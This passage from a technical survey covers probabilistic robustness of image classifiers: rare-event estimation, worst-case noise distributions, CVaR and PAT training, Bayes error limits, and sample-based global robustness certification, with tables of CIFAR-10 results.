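Webb and colleagues avoid this with multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For instance, a program can first estimate how often the margin between the top two scores falls below 3, then how often it falls below 2 among those cases, and so on until the label changes. If one perturbation in ten passes each of eight stages, the final probability is one in a hundred million, but the program never has to find anything rarer than one in ten at any stage. Zhao's guide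 lists 15 papers on estimating such probabilities, nearly all about image classification.

The accuracy of a share estimated by sampling depends on the number of samples, not the number of input dimensions, although Scher and Trügler consider sampling suitable only for inputs with few dimensions. Knowing which perturbations occur does get harder with photographs. Scher and Trügler want the tester to model the noise, measurement errors and processing mistakes of each application, possibly with a different distribution for each input. This is feasible for a handful of weather measurements but not for the thousands of pixel values that rain on a lens can alter together.

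### When nobody knows the noise

Wang and colleagues respond by taking the least favourable distribution from a permitted family P:

$$\min_{p \in P} \; P_{x' \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\big(F(x') = y\big),$$

where y is the correct label of x. The result lies between the score for any one distribution in the family and the worst-case score. If the family includes distributions that always produce the same perturbation, it equals the worst-case score, because one of them can choose an adversarial example every time.

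Their program searches only noise distributions built from mixtures of seven Gaussians. A small network outputs the settings of the mixture, which generates coarse noise. The program enlarges this noise to the size of the image and maps it into the perturbation budget. Training adjusts the mixture to reduce the classifier's margin as much as possible, and the final score comes from fresh samples. The table shows how often the ResNet-18 kept the correct label, counting only images it classified correctly without noise.

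| Perturbations | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 99.7% | 99.3% | 97.3% |
| Learned, the same for all images | 97.5% | 91.1% | 73.3% |
| Learned for each label | 95.6% | 86.5% | 64.9% |
| Learned for each image | 98.7% | 95.0% | 84.2% |
| Learned for each image and label | 96.8% | 91.0% | 76.3% |
| PGD attack | 34.9% | 6.3% | 0.05% |

The assumption of uniform noise is optimistic. At a perturbation size of 16/255, uniform noise changes the label in 3% of trials, while another type of random noise, applied identically to every image, changes it in 27%.

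Wang and colleagues describe their score as conservative, meaning that the network should do at least this well under unknown noise. The table contradicts this. Distributions that may depend on both the image and the label include all those that depend only on the label, so the minimum score over the larger set can't be higher. Yet the search found 76.3% for the larger set and 64.9% for the smaller one, so it missed considerably worse distributions in the larger set. Like an attack, the search can show that a network does this badly under some permitted noise, but it can't rule out that other permitted noise would do more damage.

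### Training for random perturbations

Adversarial training minimises the highest loss in the neighbourhood, while training on random noise minimises the average loss. Wang and colleagues describe a proposal by Rice and colleagues from 2021 that connects the two on one scale. It raises the loss L to a power q, averages over the perturbations and takes the q-th root:

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[L(x')^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}.$$

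Suppose 5% of the perturbations produce a loss of 10 and the rest produce none. The result is 0.5 for q = 1, 2.2 for q = 2 and 7.4 for q = 10. The result for q = 1 is the average loss, and as q grows, the result approaches the worst case of 10.

Robey and colleagues use the tolerance ρ instead. Their objective is the ρ-essential supremum, the lowest level that the loss exceeds for at most a share ρ of the perturbations. With ρ = 0.1, it is 0 in this example, because only 5% of the perturbations do any harm and the criterion ignores them. A program can't easily minimise this level, since small changes to the network often leave it where it was. They therefore train with the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the worst share ρ of the perturbations:

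$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho = \min_\alpha \Big\{ \alpha + \tfrac{1}{\rho}\, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\max(L(x') - \alpha,\, 0)\big] \Big\}.$$

Here α is a cut-off, and the expectation adds up the losses above it. Training can adjust the cut-off and the network's weights in turn, using random perturbations to estimate the expectation. In the example, CVaR is the average loss over the worst tenth of perturbations, which is 5 because half of them are harmless. CVaR is never lower than the ρ-essential supremum, so reducing CVaR forces that level down too.

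Robey and colleagues report that their method takes considerably less computation than adversarial training. In a later comparison on CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 2/255 and ρ = 0.1, CVaR training reached a probabilistic robust accuracy of 90.63%, against 87.98% for randomized smoothing and 76.07% for data augmentation. Zhao notes that methods of this kind do little for worst-case robustness, and suggests changing adversarial training to search for the centre of the largest region of misclassified inputs, which random noise hits most often, instead of the point with the highest loss.

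#### Probabilistic Adversarial Training

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (PAT; Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) generates attacked images with Langevin dynamics, which follows the gradient of the loss but adds random noise at every step. The network then trains on these images, with slightly less weight on those with very high loss. The table compares PAT with other methods for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. AT-PR is a 2025 method that searches for wide regions of misclassified inputs. The last two columns show how often the label stays the same under random noise at two scales.

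| Training | Unaltered | PGD attack | Noise, scale 0.1 | Noise, scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.75% | 0% | 49.82% | 16.36% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 82.00% | 45.80% | 95.26% | 77.03% |
| AT-PR | 80.33% | 40.58% | 95.25% | 78.22% |
| PAT | 82.44% | 32.53% | 95.53% | 80.62% |

Ordinary adversarial training already provides most of the protection against this noise. PAT raised accuracy under the noise by another 3.6 percentage points at the larger scale, but lowered accuracy under attack by 13 points. On CIFAR-100 with a larger network, PAT raised accuracy under the noise by more, from 58.99% to 67.12%, and lowered accuracy under attack from 24.04% to 17.26%.

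The theory behind PAT is simpler than it looks. Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound on probabilistic robustness that contains a Kullback–Leibler divergence, an entropy and a normalising constant. These terms combine into the average loss under random noise, so the bound says

$$P\big(\text{correct label}\big) \ge 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x'}[L(x')]}{L_{\min}},$$

where L<sub>min</sub> is the lowest loss that any misclassified input can have. If the average loss is a tenth of L<sub>min</sub>, at most a tenth of the perturbations can cause an error. Maximising this bound amounts to training on random noise, the simplest kind of data augmentation, but the main comparison doesn't include a network trained that way.

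The practical version also differs from the theory. It uses one perturbation per image and multiplies the loss by a small factor (0.001 in the paper's example) before computing the weights. With that factor, an image with a loss of 10 gets only 1% less weight than one with no loss. Removing the weights lowered robustness at the larger noise scale from 67.12% to 63.98% for the larger CIFAR-100 network but made no difference for a ResNet-18, so it is unclear how much the weights contribute.

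### How uncertain labels limit the score

*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) adapts the authors' earlier limit on worst-case robust accuracy to random perturbations. It shows that tolerating exceptions has the same effect on the best possible score as shrinking the neighbourhood.

The overlap argument from the unit interval explains why. Two inputs that pass with different labels can share at most 2ρ of their neighbourhoods, since each tolerates a share ρ of wrong labels. Under uniform ℓ∞ noise in n dimensions, two inputs at a distance s share at least (1 − s/2ε)<sup>n</sup> of their neighbourhoods. They must therefore be far enough apart for their smaller neighbourhoods of radius

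$$r = \varepsilon\big(1 - (2\rho)^{1/n}\big)$$

not to overlap. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest passing input would be locally robust within r at all of these inputs. The best probabilistic robust accuracy at ε is therefore no higher than the best ordinary robust accuracy at r. With n = 1, ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, the radius is 0.08, which gives the 84% found above.

For CIFAR-10, with n = 3,072, the same tolerance shrinks the radius to about 0.05% of ε. At a budget of 2/255, that is a thousandth of one brightness level, far too small to appear in an image file, so the theorem guarantees almost no worst-case robustness for photographs. It also allows probabilistic robust accuracy to come very close to ordinary accuracy. Zhang and Sun find that, for their high-dimensional datasets, the limits on probabilistic robust accuracy are close to those on accuracy for unaltered inputs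 and more than 27% above those for worst-case robustness.

The limits themselves are less certain than the comparison. Zhang and Sun calculate them with the same blurring formula that earlier gave a false maximum for the Chan dataset. For CIFAR-10, they report that CVaR training falls only 0.2% short of the limit, which puts the limit at about 91%. This is unlikely to be a real barrier, because the best ordinary networks classify 99.5% of the test images correctly and random noise of 2/255 seldom changes a prediction.

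They also conclude that a classifier should classify many random neighbours of an input and return the most common label. In their tests, voting in this way over 100 neighbours improved every classifier. It raised the CIFAR-10 network trained with data augmentation from 76.07% to 81.38%, and the CVaR network from 90.63% to 90.77%. In the running example, voting would remove the memorised mistake between 0.229 and 0.231, because that strip never contains a majority of the neighbours.

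However, their claim that voting always helps is wrong. The proof changes one input's label while keeping its neighbours' labels fixed, whereas voting can change all of them. Suppose a classifier labels an input "cat" only if it lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and outside two thin stripes, one on either side of 0.5, with a total width of 0.016. With a budget of 0.1, the input 0.5 keeps the label "cat" under 92% of perturbations and passes at ρ = 0.1. Voting removes the stripes but also shrinks the "cat" region to between 0.416 and 0.584, so the input keeps its label under only 84% of perturbations and fails.

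### A guarantee for most inputs

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, keep the strict test around each input and relax the number of inputs that have to pass. They start from the confidence-based global criterion of Athavale and colleagues, which exact verifiers can check only for small networks. Let R(X) be the distance from a random input X to the nearest input with a different label. For a radius r and a confidence threshold κ, they require

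$$P\big(R(X) < r \;\big|\; \mathrm{conf}(X) \ge \kappa\big) < \tau,$$

so that fewer than a share τ of the confidently classified inputs have an adversarial example within r. The method is as follows:

1. Draw a large number of independent inputs from the distribution that the classifier will face.
2. Record the classifier's confidence for each input, and use a robustness oracle to find R. An oracle is any program that measures this distance, such as a verifier or an attack.
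3. For each confidence level, report the smallest distance found among the inputs with at least that confidence.

For a new input with 90% confidence, the user looks up the radius reported for that level. With high probability over the draw of the sample, the statement holds simultaneously for all confidence levels up to a maximum, above which the sample contains too few inputs.

#### Why the number of pixels doesn't matter

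The proof uses an ε-net, a sample that contains at least one point from every sufficiently probable region of a given kind. The ε in this name is a probability unrelated to the perturbation budget, and is written η below.

After the oracle has run, each input can be plotted as a point in a plane, with its distance R on one axis and its confidence on the other. The inputs that violate the criterion for a given r and κ are those in the quadrant where R is below r and the confidence is at least κ. If the sample is a net for all such quadrants, any quadrant that contains no sampled point has a probability below η.

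The sample size depends on how complicated the regions are, which the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures. It is the largest number of points from which the regions can pick out every possible subset. For these quadrants it is 2, whether the inputs are single numbers or photographs. A sample of s inputs is a net with probability at least 1 − δ if

$$s \ge \frac{2}{\eta \ln 2}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + 2\ln(2s) - \ln\big(1 - e^{-s\eta/8}\big)\Big).$$

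The final guarantee covers only confidence levels reached by at least a fraction p<sub>min</sub> of inputs, and τ is then η/p<sub>min</sub>. Blohm and colleagues split the 1% chance of failure equally between the net and the estimate of how common each confidence level is. With η = 0.0001 and p<sub>min</sub> = 0.01, they need 989,534 inputs to limit exceptions to 1% of confident inputs. With η = 0.0025 and p<sub>min</sub> = 0.05, they need 31,635 inputs to limit them to 5%.

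Most of the larger sample is needed to cover every radius and confidence level at once. About 50,000 inputs without a violation would be enough for a single radius and confidence level chosen in advance. The number of pixels still affects how much computation the oracle needs for each input.

#### The experiments

Blohm and colleagues ran 230 trials on 40 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the largest with about 9.5 million parameters. They used the larger sample when the oracle was a PGD attack and the smaller one when it was LiRPA, a verifier that proves a lower bound on the distance. A run took about 39 minutes on the ordinarily trained version of the largest network and just over five hours on the adversarially trained version. They then checked the reported radii on 10,000 unseen test images.

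The guarantee held on the test images in 211 trials. Many of the 19 violations came from particular splits of the data, which Blohm and colleagues suspect didn't represent the test images well. In the worst trial with the largest network, 1.7% of the images at some confidence level fell below the promised radius, above the permitted 1%. Few images remain at the highest confidence levels, so one or two can push the share over the limit.

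These results are encouraging, but the experiments don't fully meet two conditions that the formal guarantee requires. With PGD as the oracle, R is only an upper bound on the true distance, so the guarantee covers only resistance to PGD on most inputs. Using LiRPA avoids this problem.

The other condition is that the sample comes from the right distribution. Blohm and colleagues didn't have a million new photographs, so they added Gaussian noise to validation images. They prove that if the probabilities under the sampled and real distributions differ by up to Λ, the bound becomes

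$$\tau = \frac{\eta + \Lambda}{p_{\min} - \Lambda}.$$

In the setting with 989,534 inputs, a difference of half a percentage point raises τ from 1% to over 100%, which makes the guarantee vacuous. The evidence that the method works on real images therefore comes from the check on the test set.

### Chance failures and deliberate ones

Supporters of probabilistic robustness argue that most systems face wear, sensor noise and bad weather far more often than attackers. Zhao therefore assigns worst-case robustness to security and probabilistic robustness to safety, where the aim is to keep the risk of failure below an acceptable level, not at zero. But an attacker doesn't pick perturbations at random, so a high probabilistic robustness score offers no protection against someone who can calculate one that causes an error.

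Both sides are right about the situations they have in mind, but where safety matters, a small failure rate can still mean frequent errors. If a camera delivers 30 frames a second and the classifier has a 0.3% chance of getting each one wrong, it makes a mistake about every 11 seconds, assuming the errors are independent. At a tolerance of ρ = 0.1, up to three frames a second could be wrong. An engineer who has measured the actual noise can use the estimated probability to calculate how often the classifier will fail, and then work out how the rest of the system handles those failures. This doesn't work if the engineer has assumed uniform noise for convenience, because other random noise within the same budget can cause much higher failure rates, as Wang and colleagues found.

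Even an attacker who tries perturbations at random may succeed. If each random perturbation has a 0.3% chance of changing the label, the chance that at least one of a thousand independent attempts succeeds is about 95%. The score is therefore reassuring only if the system limits the number of attempts.

The global guarantee of Blohm and colleagues offers more protection against an attacker, since the oracle searches for the worst perturbation. An exact oracle finds the memorised mistake near 0.23 from any nearby input, although random noise would usually miss it. If the verifier is sound and the sample is representative, the owner of a confident classifier may conclude that an attacker who can't choose the inputs will find only a small share of them vulnerable within the reported radius. But the guarantee doesn't identify the vulnerable inputs. An attacker who can choose which photograph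 to alter can keep trying until one works, and if 1% are vulnerable, a collection of 500 will contain about five.
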